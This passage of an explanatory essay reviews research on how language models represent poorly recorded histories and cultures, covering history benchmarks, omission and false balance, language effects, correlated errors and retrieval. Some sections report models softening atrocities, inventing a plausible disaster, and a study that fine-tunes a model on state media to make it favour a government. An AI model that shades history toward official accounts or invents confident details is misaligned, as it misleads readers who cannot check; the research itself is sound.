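| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2 | 42.6 | 40.8 |
| Oceania | 3 | 38.0 | 40.5 |

Europe came sixth of the eight regions for both models, only 2 or 3 points ahead of sub-Saharan Africa. The regions are also oddly defined. "Europe" includes the Lena River valley in Siberia. "North America" consists of the Finger Lakes, in what is now New York State, and Cahokia, a large Indigenous settlement near modern St Louis, so its score mostly reflects how well the models handle Indigenous societies. The sub-Saharan African score covers only the Ghanaian coast and the inland delta of the Niger, which can hardly represent the rest of the region. The models did clearly worse on Oceania than on most regions, and somewhat worse on sub-Saharan Africa, but the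 results don't show a general Western advantage.

GPT-4 Turbo scored 55.3 per cent on questions about the years from 8000 to 6000 BCE and 38.7 per cent on those about 1500 to 2000 CE, although far more records survive from the later period. General knowledge may be enough to answer many questions about very early societies. A model trained on nothing about a particular Neolithic village can still answer correctly that it had no written laws. If that explains the scores, a good result on a thinly recorded period doesn't show much knowledge of the people who lived then.

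Seshat records what historians don't know, but the test used only entries that had one of the four values, so "nobody knows" was not a possible answer. The test therefore can't show whether a model's answers acknowledge gaps in the evidence. The student asking about Thiaroye needs that acknowledgement most.

### What a list of traits leaves out

Describing a society as a list of present and absent traits is an interpretation, because whoever writes the list chooses which traits to include. The Incas kept accounts on knotted cords called khipus, but a list that covers writing and not cords would record only that they had no writing. Such a list might record the Tarrel before the dam as having no writing, courts or army. It would leave out the forty days of mourning and the rules about who may tell the story of the flood.

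Seshat's board chose the traits to help answer open research questions in history and archaeology, and published work using the databank has concentrated on social complexity and warfare. Research assistants then filled in the entries, mostly from English-language sources. Outside experts had reviewed about 14,000 of the 36,000 entries, though Hauser and colleagues expect further review to change fewer than 5 per cent of the rest. They acknowledge that the choice of traits may reflect the board members' backgrounds.

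There is still a good case for Seshat's common list of questions. Without it, nobody could compare Oceania with Europe, and every entry comes with a written explanation and references. The multiple-choice test leaves out the explanations and references. A model with a perfect score would have learned how Seshat classifies a society, which may be quite different from how that society's descendants would describe it.

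### Newer models and harder questions

The Complexity Science Hub, where several of the researchers work, hoped to repeat the test with newer models such as OpenAI's o3. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page still lists only seven models. *Reasoning4Sciences*, a survey published in June 2026, reports that researchers had not systematically used historical tasks to test dedicated reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

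Newer models do extremely well on school history exams, at least. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the history papers from Poland's school-leaving exam for 2023 to 2025, in Polish. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2 per cent, while the average student scored 44.1 per cent. These two models did about equally well on Polish and world history. The other six scored between 2.3 and 10.8 points lower on Polish history than on world history.

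This suggests that better models can close a national gap when the country has published as much about itself as Poland has. But the papers and official answers are online, so the models may have seen them in training.

The essay marks are less impressive than they look. When a topic called for arguing against the statement in the question, GPT-5.4 failed to do so in two-thirds of its attempts, but this hardly affected its marks. Across all the models, essays that argued for the wrong side averaged 14.68 out of 15, compared with 14.69 for those that argued for the right side.

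One recurring error, which Trzoss and colleagues call "source decontextualization", matters a good deal for disputed histories. In a student exercise on working out which of several documents was written first, most of the models relied on the events the documents described instead of who had written them and when. A model that makes this error would treat an army report on Thiaroye simply as information about what happened, whereas a historian would begin with the fact that the army wrote it after its own troops had killed people.

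Models also still seem to have trouble with thin records. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, tested 18 models on 400 questions about China's imperial civil service exams, which ran for more than 1,300 years. Historians wrote the questions and nearly 11,000 criteria for marking the answers. Even the best models struggled, partly because the historians had discarded questions that were too easy.

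The comparison between dynasties is more informative. Most of the models did well on the Tang, Song and Ming but had difficulty with the Liao and Jin, which left fewer records. The Khitans, who founded the Liao, and the Jurchens, who founded the Jin, came from north of China, and much of what survives about their dynasties is in Chinese histories compiled after they fell. A low score on the Liao or Jin could therefore reflect the shortage of records in general, the shortage of records by the Khitans and Jurchens themselves, or both.

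The same model can score very differently on different history tests. GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.8 per cent on a standard multiple-choice test of high-school world history but 46.0 on HiST-LLM. In *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, Hutchinson (2026) compares five history benchmarks and finds that performance falls sharply when models can't have seen the questions in training, when the subject is global instead of Western, and when they have to write an answer instead of choosing one.

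That pattern is believable, but benchmarks usually differ in several of these ways at once, so we can't tell from five of them which difference matters most. The Polish exam is also a partial exception, since many of its questions required written answers in a language other than English. Hutchinson concludes that historical reasoning is beyond current "frontier" models, but he submitted the article in November 2025, before either of the top two models in the Polish study came out, so his conclusion may already be too harsh.

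A good answer about Thiaroye would separate evidence from inference, as Seshat does. The figure of 35 deaths comes from army documents, although one army report gave 70. The higher estimates are inferred partly from the gap between the number of men who boarded a ship in France and the number the army later accounted for. A chatbot that answers only "35" presents a claim in a document as fact. It could instead explain where the figures come from in three sentences and add that nobody has a complete list of the dead.

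### One side recorded more

The best evidence on how a powerful author can influence a model comes from present-day politics. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines six studies. One is the comparison across 37 countries, which shows only a correlation between low media freedom and pro-government answers. The other five examine China and try to establish how state media content gets into models' answers.

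Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open training corpus, for runs of words that matched news the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese part of the corpus. That was about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 per cent.

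The number is high because official wording gets copied. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, explains in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that the same phrases move through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages until they look like part of the general background. An audit that counts pages by publisher, like Li and colleagues', would miss copies on other sites.

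Finding text in a corpus doesn't prove that it changes a model's answers, so Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B, a small open model, on extra state-coordinated news. With as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80 per cent of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Princeton SPIA reports that training on other Chinese text had less effect, so the additional Chinese text alone doesn't explain the change.

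Commercial models' answers were consistent with training on similar text. Nine people compared the models' Chinese and English answers to the same questions, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3 per cent of comparisons.

The training experiment probably exaggerates the effect of any given document, because text added all at once at the end of training may have more influence than the same text scattered through an enormous corpus. The questions were also about governments and leaders, not past events. A model would probably absorb an official version of a massacre in the same way, but these studies don't test that.

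A model may give a government's version of events because of its training text or because of rules its developer must follow. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* examines China's content rules for AI companies. A Chinese model that won't discuss an event because of these rules may still have learned a lot about it.

### Leaving out the worst part

*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) tested how models write about past events, using HistoricalMisinfo, a dataset of 500 contested events from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. For each event, the researchers wrote a factual account based on mainstream scholarship and a revisionist one based on distortions that governments or political movements had promoted. They then had five small or medium-sized models write about every event in 11 formats, including a textbook passage, a museum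 label and a social media post.

Three other models judged whether each response was closer to the factual account. With neutral prompts, the share of responses that most judges did not rate as closer to that account ranged from 10.6 per cent for Grok-3-mini to 31.6 per cent for Mistral 7B.

The judges next sorted these responses into four types:

- The response presents the revisionist account as true.
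- It mentions the event but omits or softens the worst facts.
- It treats the two accounts as equally valid, or supplies the opposing arguments without concluding which is right.
- It is mostly factual, with some hedging or minor errors.

Outright revisionism was rare, making up between 0.8 and 4.2 per cent of the responses that failed the first check. Omission was the most common fault for most models. For GPT-4.1-mini, it made up 54.5 per cent of the ratings, and false balance another 28.5 per cent. Ortu and colleagues give the example of describing a genocide as "population displacement during conflict", which a reader who knows nothing about the event has no reason to question.

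Some of the responses counted in the headline figures were only mildly flawed. About a sixth of GPT-4.1-mini's ratings were "mostly factual", the mildest type. Some formats also make the faults that the judges were looking for more likely. A request for debate arguments almost requires two sides, and a 280-character social media post has to omit nearly everything. Fact checks and textbook passages scored much better.

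The figures also depend heavily on which model judges the responses. GPT-4.1-mini's rate was 8.3 per cent under one judge and 28.2 per cent under another. The judges' majority verdict agreed fairly well with five human raters, but on a sample of only 30 responses.

One response shows how a gap can be mistaken for revisionism. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded near Kyshtym in the Urals, and the Soviet government hid the disaster. A prompt asked for a museum label about "a significant industrial accident" in the Soviet Union that year, without naming it. The model invented a dam burst on 24 August that killed hundreds of people. This story doesn't follow the Soviet version of events. The model seems to have responded to a vague request by making up a plausible disaster.

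The dataset is a poor basis for comparing countries. Seven countries supply 84.2 per cent of the entries, leaving 79 events for the other 38 countries and regions, or about two each. Iran had the highest rate of non-factual responses, based on a single event. Germany and Russia each had dozens of events, and their rates were 11.4 and 12.2 per cent. Ortu and colleagues suggest that thorough documentation and international agreement about Nazi and Stalinist crimes may have helped the models, which is plausible but untested.

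No professional historians helped write the paired accounts, and most of the sources were in English or from Western scholarship. If the researchers had used an older English account of Thiaroye as their factual version, a response that gave 300 deaths might have counted against the model.

Thiaroye also shows why false balance is difficult to score. The army called the soldiers' protest a mutiny, and a court convicted 34 of them. A chatbot that presents "mutiny" and "massacre" as equally valid descriptions gives the army's version too much credit, especially since France's president acknowledged in 2024 that it was a massacre. But the number of dead is disputed. An answer that gives both estimates, 35 and 300 to 400, is accurate, yet a scoring scheme with one true account and one false one could easily mark it as evasive.

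The wording of a question can push a model towards a false account much further than its training does. When Ortu and colleagues explicitly asked for the revisionist version, between 80.7 and 96.9 per cent of responses were non-factual. Complying is sometimes acceptable, since a teacher may want an example of propaganda for a lesson. But a student who has read only the army's account may ask why the soldiers at Thiaroye mutinied without realising that the question takes a side.

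### Different records in different languages

Russians celebrate Alexander Popov as the inventor of radio, while Italians credit Guglielmo Marconi. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 21 such disputes to test whether a model's answer depends on the language of the question. They collected 75,896 answers from 11 models in 12 languages.

The models generally acknowledged the disputes. They treated the credit as fully contested in 60.5 per cent of answers, and named a main inventor but mentioned a rival or the dispute in another 34.9 per cent. In the remaining 4.6 per cent, they named one person as a settled fact and left out everyone else, which Guey and colleagues call erasure.

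Most users would see a higher rate than this, because most of the questions already named two candidates, as in "Who invented the radio, Popov or Marconi?" Answers to these questions erased all the rivals 3.1 per cent of the time, compared with 11.2 per cent for open questions such as "Who invented the radio?" The rate also varied a lot between disputes: it was zero for calculus but 23.6 per cent for insulin, where Frederick Banting is far better known than the Romanian scientist Nicolae Paulescu.

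Which rivals the models mentioned depended on the language.

| Person | Invention or discovery | Associated language | Named when asked in it (%) | Named in other languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov | Radio | Russian | 85 | 48 |
| Bi Sheng | Movable-type printing | Chinese | 98 | 79 |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont | Aeroplane | Portuguese | 81 | 66 |
| Philipp Reis | Telephone | German | 65 | 51 |
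| Choe Yun-ui | Movable-type printing | Korean | 71 | 59 |
| Wright brothers | Aeroplane | English | 99 | 98 |
| Isaac Newton | Calculus | English | 100 | 100 |

The models named the Wright brothers and Newton almost every time, whatever the language. People with less international fame were named most often in the language of the country that claims them. A Brazilian who asks about the aeroplane in Portuguese will very probably read about both Santos-Dumont and the Wright brothers, while someone who asks in English is less likely to read about Santos-Dumont.

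A response can name Popov without crediting him with the invention, and hearing about a local figure is often useful. The percentages cover every type of question, including ones about two other people, so 48 per cent is not the chance that an English speaker who asks who invented the radio will read about Popov. The comparison between languages is still fair because each language had the same mix of questions.

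The cause is less clear. Guey and colleagues counted the ways each country commemorates its inventor, such as holidays, banknotes and statues, and found a larger language effect for inventors with more commemorations. But Choe Yun-ui gained 11 points in Korean despite having no recorded commemorations. The length of an inventor's Wikipedia article in each language didn't explain the effect either. The models nearly always replied in the language of the question, so the study can't separate the effect of reading a question in Russian from the effect of writing an answer in Russian.

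The choice of model may matter too. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that YandexGPT, which supports only Russian and English, may reflect the views in Russian texts more strongly than a model trained to handle many languages. In the inventions study, though, the differences in erasure between models did not consistently follow the developer's region.

Disputes over territory and national origins show a similar pattern. Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025), in *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, asked 13 models to answer "yes" or "no" to 14 statements in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English. The answers in the four languages nearly agreed that Romania's wartime regime was responsible for the crimes of the Holocaust there. But the answers in Hungarian differed from the rest on whether Transylvania, which Romania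 gained from Hungary after the First World War, was predominantly Romanian in 1918.

Some of that divergence is random variation. When Cocu and colleagues repeated the questions four times, the models gave the same answer every time in only 75 to 81 per cent of cases, depending on the language. Forcing a "yes" or "no" also hides any qualifications a model would have added. Still, the near-agreement on the Holocaust suggests language matters less where the historical record is extensive and historians largely agree.

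These studies used languages with a lot of online text, and nine of the 12 in the inventions study were European. Guey and colleagues warn that communities with little online text can't count on the kind of advantage Popov gets in Russian. A student who asks about Thiaroye in Wolof may therefore get a translation of what the model learned from French and English. The soldiers came from all over French West Africa, so many of their families speak Bambara, Mooré or other languages that are just as scarce in training text.

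The army's reports are in French, but so is much of the African writing that challenges them, so asking a model in French could produce either version. If its French and English answers both give 35, that is weak confirmation of the figure, because both may come from the same army report.

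## Why readers cannot see the gaps

Suppose the nurse carefully checks the chatbot's history of the Tarrel before printing it for new staff. She considers how confident the page sounds, looks for omissions and asks a second chatbot. She then asks the first chatbot what it doesn't know and tries to find out what text its developer used. Each check can catch some errors, but all of them can easily miss a gap in the data.

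### Confident wording and long explanations

A person who had read only three documents about the valley would probably write a short, cautious page. A language model learns to write fluently from its whole corpus, so its answer can read the same whether it is based on three documents or three million.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well readers can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. In their first experiment, 122 people each saw a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, participants rated the correct one higher about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The probabilities that the models had assigned to their own answers, which chatbots don't normally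 display, were higher for the correct answer 75 to 78 per cent of the time.

The models therefore had some information about their own reliability that readers never saw. A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered people's trust, so readers do use these warnings when they get them. Longer explanations raised trust without making people better at spotting wrong answers.

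Participants' own judgement didn't help much either. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions. Steyvers and colleagues had picked questions that most participants knew little about, so the results are a poor guide to everyday use but a fairly good one to the situation of a nurse reading about a people she has only just met. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, and newer chatbots may express doubt more often.

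*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) covers English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. In the study, bilingual people saw hard geography questions with the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's...", and said whether they would rely on the reply or look the answer up. They relied heavily on confident openings, and even more on plain ones that expressed neither confidence nor doubt. Chatbots usually answer in that plain style unless asked to do otherwise.

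When Rathi and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to state its confidence, 15 per cent of its most confident answers were wrong, with a rate of 11 per cent in English and 18 per cent in Mandarin. The model hedged far more in Japanese, but bilingual people were also more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, perhaps because Japanese speakers often hedge out of habit or politeness. A warning that works in one language may therefore have little effect in another.

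### Looking for what is missing

If the chatbot invents a Tarrel festival, a reader can see the claim and look it up. Omissions are harder to check. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that missing information leaves no passage in the output to inspect. Every sentence about the dam may be true, but a new member of staff who has never heard of the forty days of mourning has no reason to wonder why the page doesn't mention them.

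In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts evaluated AI answers about academic papers. All ten noticed incomplete answers without being prompted to look for them, and they worried that people who hadn't read a paper closely would never know that the answer had skipped an important section.

The nurse could ask a chatbot to look for omissions, but models are also bad at finding them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested models on finding errors in clinical notes, using eight versions of the instructions and scoring method. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, the eight versions scored 0.79 to 0.94 at detecting added or altered content, but 0.50 to 0.63 at detecting omissions. When the missing fact was critical, the best version scored only 0.68.

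A model may also suggest additions whether or not anything is missing. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewing lists of acceptable answers proposed about one extra item for each list that was already complete. When two items were missing, the models found them only 10 to 15 per cent of the time. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models did worse when a text had fewer gaps and much better when a placeholder marked each one, but a history of the Tarrel that leaves out the elders' account has no such placeholder.

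Some patterns show up only when someone compares many replies. McKenna and Tshuma noticed the racial pattern in their South African stories because they had collected dozens of them. A user who asks for a single story sees a sympathetic piece of writing and nothing to object to.

A Tarrel elder would notice within a minute that the clinic's page leaves out the drowned villages. But the page is for new staff, so she will probably never see it.

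### Who does the checking

Members of poorly represented communities also use chatbots, and they have to do some of the checking themselves. In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 users in Kenya and Nigeria. The title refers to the burden on users when an AI system doesn't suit their language, culture or internet connection, or gives them information they can't rely on.

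About 85 per cent of respondents said they checked AI answers against other sources. They most often used Google (64.5 per cent), then academic or other authoritative databases (24.1 per cent) and Wikipedia (13.9 per cent). The table shows how checking varied among the 385 respondents whose complaints fitted the researchers' categories.

| Type of complaint | Checked answers, among people with it (%) | Checked answers, among people without it (%) |
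|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, misinformation or no sources | 91.5 | 80.8 |
| Cultural or linguistic problems | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Slow or unreliable connection | 80.7 | 87.2 |
| Difficulty with prompts | 83.3 | 84.6 |

People who doubted the facts checked more, and this was the only difference larger than chance would readily explain. Those who felt that a chatbot misunderstood their culture or language didn't clearly check more, although this was the most common type of complaint (52 per cent). Many in that group were complaining about accents, which don't call for fact-checking. Another possible reason is that a search can't settle whether an answer has misunderstood how a family works, even though it can settle a date.

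People with poor connections reported checking slightly less, perhaps because checking also uses data, but the difference could easily be chance. Oyemike and colleagues recruited through social media and professional networks, 95 per cent of their respondents were under 35, and they had no comparison group in richer countries. The survey therefore shows that these users report a lot of checking, but it can't show whether they check more than people in London or Chicago.

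Another weakness of checking with Google is that it searches much of the same web that the models learned from. A search for the Tarrel's history may lead back to the ministry's page.

### Asking the same chatbot again

The nurse might ask her question several times and trust the answer if it stays the same. Ding (2026) tested this idea in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* by comparing models' answers across 50 attempts at the same question, using hard multiple-choice science questions and competition mathematics. More consistent answers were more likely to be right, but the relationship was weak. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time in 77 per cent of the science cases, and 48 per cent of those answers were wrong. A smaller model in the same family was less consistent but about as accurate.

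These questions are much harder than most that people ask, and GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, but the mechanism probably applies more widely. If a model gives the neighbours' fasting dates as the Tarrel's, it will probably repeat the same wrong dates even if asked ten times.

Challenging the answer may not help either. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined sets of eight answers to medical questions in which all eight agreed. Between 13 and 22 per cent of the unanimous answers were wrong on three standard tests, and 79 per cent on a very difficult one. An instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 unanimous answers. Documents containing counter-evidence changed between 14 and 27 per cent of the wrong answers and only 3 to 6 per cent of the right ones, but the nurse would need to have that evidence already.

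### Asking a different chatbot

A second opinion is most useful when the two advisers make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random from the three wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies built them.

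Picking at random is an easy standard to beat, since good multiple-choice questions include tempting wrong answers that would also attract people. But newer models still fail on many of the same questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1, on a mixture of general knowledge, science and mathematics. The average correlation between two models' errors was only slightly lower when different companies had made them (0.46) than when the same company had made both (0.53).

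Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows what such a correlation means. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

share both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two chatbots each get 20 per cent of questions wrong. They would both be wrong on 4 per cent of questions if their errors were unrelated, but on about 11 per cent with Chen's correlation of 0.46.

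The nurse can see whether the two answers agree, but not whether both are wrong. The next table estimates how often an agreed answer would be wrong, combining Chen's correlation with Kim and colleagues' finding that when two models are both wrong, they pick the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The figures come from different sets of questions, so this is only a rough illustration.

| Each chatbot's error rate | Agreed answers that are wrong, if errors were unrelated | Agreed answers that are wrong, with the measured overlap |
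|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 9% |
| 50% | 25% | 38% |

Agreement between chatbots still lowers the chance of an error, from 20 per cent to 9 per cent in the first row. But on a subject where each chatbot is wrong half the time, as one might be about the Tarrel, more than a third of the answers they agree on would still be wrong.

Gorbett and colleagues measured how often models accept the same false claims by having 15 open models judge whether claims were true. In the worst case, 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The researchers also compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, using classifiers applied to the models' internal activity. Mixing families made the errors less correlated but barely changed how often both models accepted a false claim. The rate fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one type of classifier and rose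 from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with another.

They also tried a check that needs no answer key: asking a model about a claim and its opposite. A model that accepts both "The Tarrel fast before the harvest" and "The Tarrel fast after the harvest" must be wrong about one of them. Depending on the set of claims, this exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of the errors that two models' answers shared. It missed the rest because those answers were consistent. For example, a model that has learned the calendar of the Tarrel's neighbours will accept the wrong date and reject the right one.

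### Do models share errors about cultures?

Most of these tests used mathematics, science and general knowledge. Two studies cover topics closer to the nurse's questions, and both report a great deal of overlap.

In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) asked four models from American and Chinese companies 3,000 yes-or-no questions about 300 of the world's writing systems, such as whether a script runs from right to left. Each model got between 74.5 and 81.5 per cent right. All four got the same 172 questions wrong, compared with the five or six or so expected if their errors were unrelated.

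Some of these shared errors may be faults in the answer key. About 44 per cent of them concerned whether a script was "used for religion", which historians could reasonably dispute. Claude, one of the four models, had also helped to build the database. Without the religion questions, 97 shared errors remain, still far more than chance predicts, although some questions are harder than others and this could account for part of the overlap. Fukui attributes the overlap to the text that all the models learned from, which is a likely explanation, but the experiment didn't test it.

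*Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) compared what people in nine countries considered important in their own culture with what Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote about it. The researchers sorted both into 11 subjects, such as food, customs and architecture, and calculated each model's error on a subject by subtracting the people's percentage from the model's. The errors were almost identical across the three models, with correlations of about 0.97. The paper concludes that switching models does almost nothing to solve the problem.

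The 0.97 probably overstates the similarity, because all three sets of errors come from subtracting the same human figures. Architecture and physical spaces made up 45 per cent of what people mentioned. Suppose they make up 8 per cent of one model's answers and 14 per cent of another's. The second share is nearly twice the first, yet the errors, −37 and −31 points, look much alike. People were also answering a short question about "cultural artifacts, practices or other attributes", while the models wrote long replies that touched on nearly everything.

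Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, make a related criticism of research on how similar models' creative writing is. They found that much of the measured similarity comes from the models all answering the same prompt, though some remained after they accounted for this. Comparisons of models' answers to cultural questions also need to account for the effect of a shared prompt.

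There is reason for caution about the Tarrel even without the 0.97 figure. If two companies trained their models on copies of the same ministry press release, agreement between the models doesn't independently confirm the release, any more than two newspapers printing it would. And if neither company's training data includes when the Tarrel fast, both models may well give the same neighbours' dates instead.

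### Asking what the training text lacked

The nurse could ask the chatbot what its training text lacked about the Tarrel. It would probably reply that its information may come mainly from outsiders and leave out oral history. That is true of the Tarrel, but also of almost every small community. A model could give this answer without having learned anything about the Tarrel, because it could learn the wording from the many web articles about bias in AI.

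A model keeps no record of which documents it learned from, and if a filter deleted the retired teacher's page, the model has no trace of it. A model can sometimes give a useful warning that it has little information, because its internal signals partly track how familiar a name is. But "I have little information about the Tarrel" is much easier to get right than "I learned the ministry's account and not the families'". The second would require the model to track who wrote what and work out what other people would have written.

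A reader can test a chatbot's disclaimer about the Tarrel by asking the same question about a well-documented people and about one that doesn't exist. If the chatbot gives much the same disclaimer for all three, the disclaimer carries no information about the Tarrel.

Models' poor performance at other kinds of self-assessment is a reason to doubt what they say about their own gaps. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six leading models could identify a teenager's writing. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the answer was wrong. One model wrote a detailed diagnosis of its own errors, yet it was the least accurate and most confident of the six when it judged the texts blind. The task was narrow and didn't involve training data, but it shows that a model's thoughtful account of its own faults can be a poor guide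 to its reliability.

### Links, test scores and disclosed training data

Many chatbots now add links that the nurse could follow, but links affect trust whether or not anyone opens them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), an experiment on a sample representative of the US population, found that references raised trust in AI answers even when the references were wrong or invented. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), a smaller experiment, found that even random citations increased trust. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, perhaps because of what they found or because suspicious people check more.

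Opening a cited link is a good way to catch an invented fact. It is less useful for finding a gap, because a citation supports only what the answer includes. The history of the Tarrel could cite the ministry accurately in every line and still leave things out.

She could also look up the model's test scores, but these can mislead. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, correctly answered 89.9 per cent of multiple-choice questions about the Igbo, one of Nigeria's largest peoples. When it had to write its own answers to 59 of the questions, human evaluators judged only two fully correct. That standard is strict, so many of the others may have been partly right, but a buyer who saw only the first score would expect a very different result. Many communities have no such test, and Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*,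 found that none of 16 evaluation resources documented which users its scores were meant to represent.

Oyemike and colleagues note that developers of recent commercial models have withheld the kind of training data breakdown that an earlier developer published. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, companies averaged 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The drop is approximate because some of the index's questions had changed. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

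Since August 2025, the European Union has required companies that release new general-purpose models there to publish a summary of the training data. Companies have until August 2027 to do the same for models that were already on the market. Under the European Commission's template, companies list the main datasets and, for pages they scraped themselves, the top 10 per cent of web domains, ranked by how much content each supplied. Small companies can list fewer domains.

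The nurse could see from such a list that a model had learned a lot from government websites. But a small website with one account of the flooding would almost certainly fall in the other 90 per cent, so she couldn't tell whether the model had used the teacher's page. Even a complete list of domains would not show which pages a filter had deleted, or which accounts nobody had put online.

### Encyclopaedias and experts have gaps too

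This problem is older than chatbots. An encyclopaedia article about the dam can leave out the Tarrel and still look complete. An anthropologist who spent one summer with three families may write "the Tarrel believe" as confidently as any chatbot, and a reader in another country cannot tell which families she never met. Chatbots have one advantage over books, since readers can ask them follow-up questions.

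However, reference works make some of their gaps visible. Someone who looks up an obscure river on Wikipedia may find no article, or one that the editors have labelled incomplete. A chatbot can produce a paragraph about almost any river on request, and it has no index where a reader could notice a missing entry. Readers can also find out where an anthropologist worked and whom she interviewed, and rival scholars have a professional interest in pointing out what she missed.

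The more important difference is who can see the text. The Pitjantjatjara Council could go to court over Charles Mountford's book because it was on sale. The administrator of the Greenlandic Wikipedia could complain about its machine-written articles because anyone could read them. A chatbot's reply usually appears on one person's screen, and the next person to ask may get different wording. If a Tarrel patient happens to see the history at the clinic and objects, the nurse can correct her copy, but a clinic in the next town that asks the same chatbot will probably still get a history that begins with the dam.

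## What reduces the gaps or makes them visible

A chatbot can give everyone who asks a better history of the Tarrel only if the Tarrel's own account is in the documents it searches or the text that developers train it on. Otherwise, its reply needs a warning that refers the reader to somebody who knows the history. Some remedies fill a gap in the data and a few change how the history is interpreted, while others do neither but help a reader notice that something is missing.

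### Answering from fetched documents

The cheapest way to fill a gap is usually retrieval, in which a program finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. *Injecting Knowledge from Social Science Journals to Improve Indonesian Cultural Understanding* (2026) divides the process into indexing, retrieval and generation. In a typical system, indexing means cutting documents into passages and converting each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program then converts the question in the same way and retrieves the few passages whose numbers are closest. The model generates an answer with those passages in its prompt.

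If the clinic put the Tarrel calendar in such a collection, a question about fasting would probably retrieve the right line. The work might take an afternoon, and the clinic could correct or delete the page at any time. Retrieval also makes gaps easier to see, because the nurse can open the passages the model used.

Retrieval works well for obscure facts that somebody has written down. Kandpal and colleagues found that it made models' accuracy depend less on how often a fact appeared in the training text. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), Alex Mallen and colleagues tested models on about 14,000 questions. Small models with retrieval beat much larger models without it on rare subjects, but on famous ones the retrieved passages sometimes caused errors on questions the model could answer without them. The Indonesian paper describes a similar gain on a test about the Hakka, a Han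 Chinese people with their own language, when models retrieved from a collection built mainly from Hakka-language Wikipedia.

Most of these tests relied on Wikipedia, so they provide little evidence about peoples who have no article there. If nobody has written down a people's rules for a mourning household, a search will return either nothing useful or a neighbouring people's rules, which the model may then repeat with a link to the source.

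Even when a collection contains the Tarrel's account, the program may not fetch it. Suppose the collection holds 40 passages from the ministry and one from the retired teacher, all equally relevant to a question about the valley, and the program fetches five. The teacher's passage has a 12 per cent chance of being among them. Limiting each publisher to one or two passages would help a lot, but not if every publisher copied the ministry.

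*Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (2025) compares web search with searches of ready-made collections of cultural facts. Web search improved models' scores on multiple-choice tests of everyday knowledge and social norms in many countries. The collections helped less, partly because they covered too little. In two of them, between 19 and 25 per cent of the entries were about the United States.

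But web search also made models more likely to endorse stereotypes, presumably because many web pages state them as facts. Human judges saw no improvement in how familiar the models seemed with a culture. The paper distinguishes knowing facts about a culture from writing like someone who has lived in it, and retrieval improved only the first.

Fetching a passage doesn't guarantee that the model will interpret it correctly either. Badhe and colleagues describe a medical test in which open models failed to identify about 60 per cent of rare diseases even when the prompt listed the patient's relevant signs. The program could fail in a similar way earlier, when it chooses passages. If it treats "the house is heavy" as a phrase about sadness, it may fetch a leaflet on depression and miss the note on mourning.

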